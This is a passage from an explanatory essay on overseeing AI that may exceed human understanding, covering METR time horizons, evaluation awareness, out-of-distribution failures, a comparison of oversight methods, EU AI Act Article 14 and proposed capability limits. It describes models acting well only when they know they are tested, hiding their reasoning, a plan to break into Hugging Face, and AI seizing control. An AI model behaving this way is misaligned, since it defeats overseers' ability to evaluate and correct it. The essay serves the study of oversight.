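METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate holds, they would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. To test models at that level, researchers would have to find skilled people willing to spend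 weeks on each task.

Good test results can also mislead. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that current models are fully aware of being evaluated, and points out that an AI that wanted companies to use it widely would behave well in every test. Translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations revealed this awareness when the model hadn't mentioned it, which shows why it helps to combine methods.

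Even an honest model may behave differently in situations unlike its tests. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, gave an example in an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026. Google DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When the researchers taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write racist poems. Irving expects a bigger change when models overtake the people supervising them, and says none of the existing evidence comes from such models.

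If a model writes a racist poem, its developers can delete the poem and retrain the model, but some failures can't be undone. Testing power grid software in a small region would risk only a local blackout, but nobody can run a similar small-scale test of whether an AI would try to take control of a country if it had the chance.

### How much the limits of human understanding matter

The value of each method depends partly on why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. They may lack concepts that they could learn, as Deutsch would expect, or that they could never form, as McGinn would. Or the reasoning may be too long.

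| Method | If people can learn any concept | If some concepts are closed to people | If length and time are the only barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Useful, though people may learn the concepts too late to decide | Can reveal a plan to cheat, but not a flaw that involves a closed concept | Very useful, since other programs can pick out the passages worth reading |
| Translating internal activity | Could help to teach people the AI's concepts | Can reveal familiar things, such as a suspicion of being tested, but may mistranslate the rest | Very useful, if auditors know what to search for |
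| Formal explanations | A safeguard while people catch up | The most useful method, if people can define the harm | Very useful, because a computer does the long part |
| Testing by results | Useful for harms that people can recognise and recover from | Equally useful, since people need only recognise the result | Useful, unless the harm takes too long to appear |

The entries for formal explanations describe what ARC hopes for, and the other entries assume that the model isn't successfully hiding anything. That assumption may matter more than the differences between the columns. People could easily have understood the plan to break into Hugging Face, but nobody was reading it at the time.

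Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly better than people. He says methods that rely on preventing malicious behaviour will probably fail at some point because people won't recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out. They could lack a concept they need to recognise it, but he also worries that they won't understand an AI's solutions quickly enough to use them.

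### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to notice when the system behaves unexpectedly, and to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In 2026 the EU delayed the start date to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as electricity supply. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

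Overseers could know a system's abilities and limits without following its reasoning, much as a pilot can know when an autopilot is unreliable, so the article could work even if McGinn is right. Interpreting the output correctly is harder when the output is a ten-million-step argument. The article is most specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This makes sense for faces, which people are good at comparing, but a second engineer who can't follow the grid argument adds very little.

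The article may also not cover ordinary control software that an AI has written, even if nobody at the operator can fully explain it.

### Limiting the gap

Another approach to oversight is to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on such limits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

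Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n words. If each probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words every time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

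Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how well it does a task. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, and can teach it to hide what it is doing if developers reward the wrong thing.

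Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted the next token better than people did. Those models were much worse than people at most other things, so a better perplexity score is little evidence of whether people can oversee a model.

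A more relevant measure would be how often auditors catch problems that researchers have planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did a version of this by training a model to misbehave and asking AI auditors to find out how. The auditors did better when they could read translations of the model's activations. Companies could agree not to build more capable models unless auditors kept finding most of the planted problems, although this would test the auditors only on the kinds of problem people had thought to plant.
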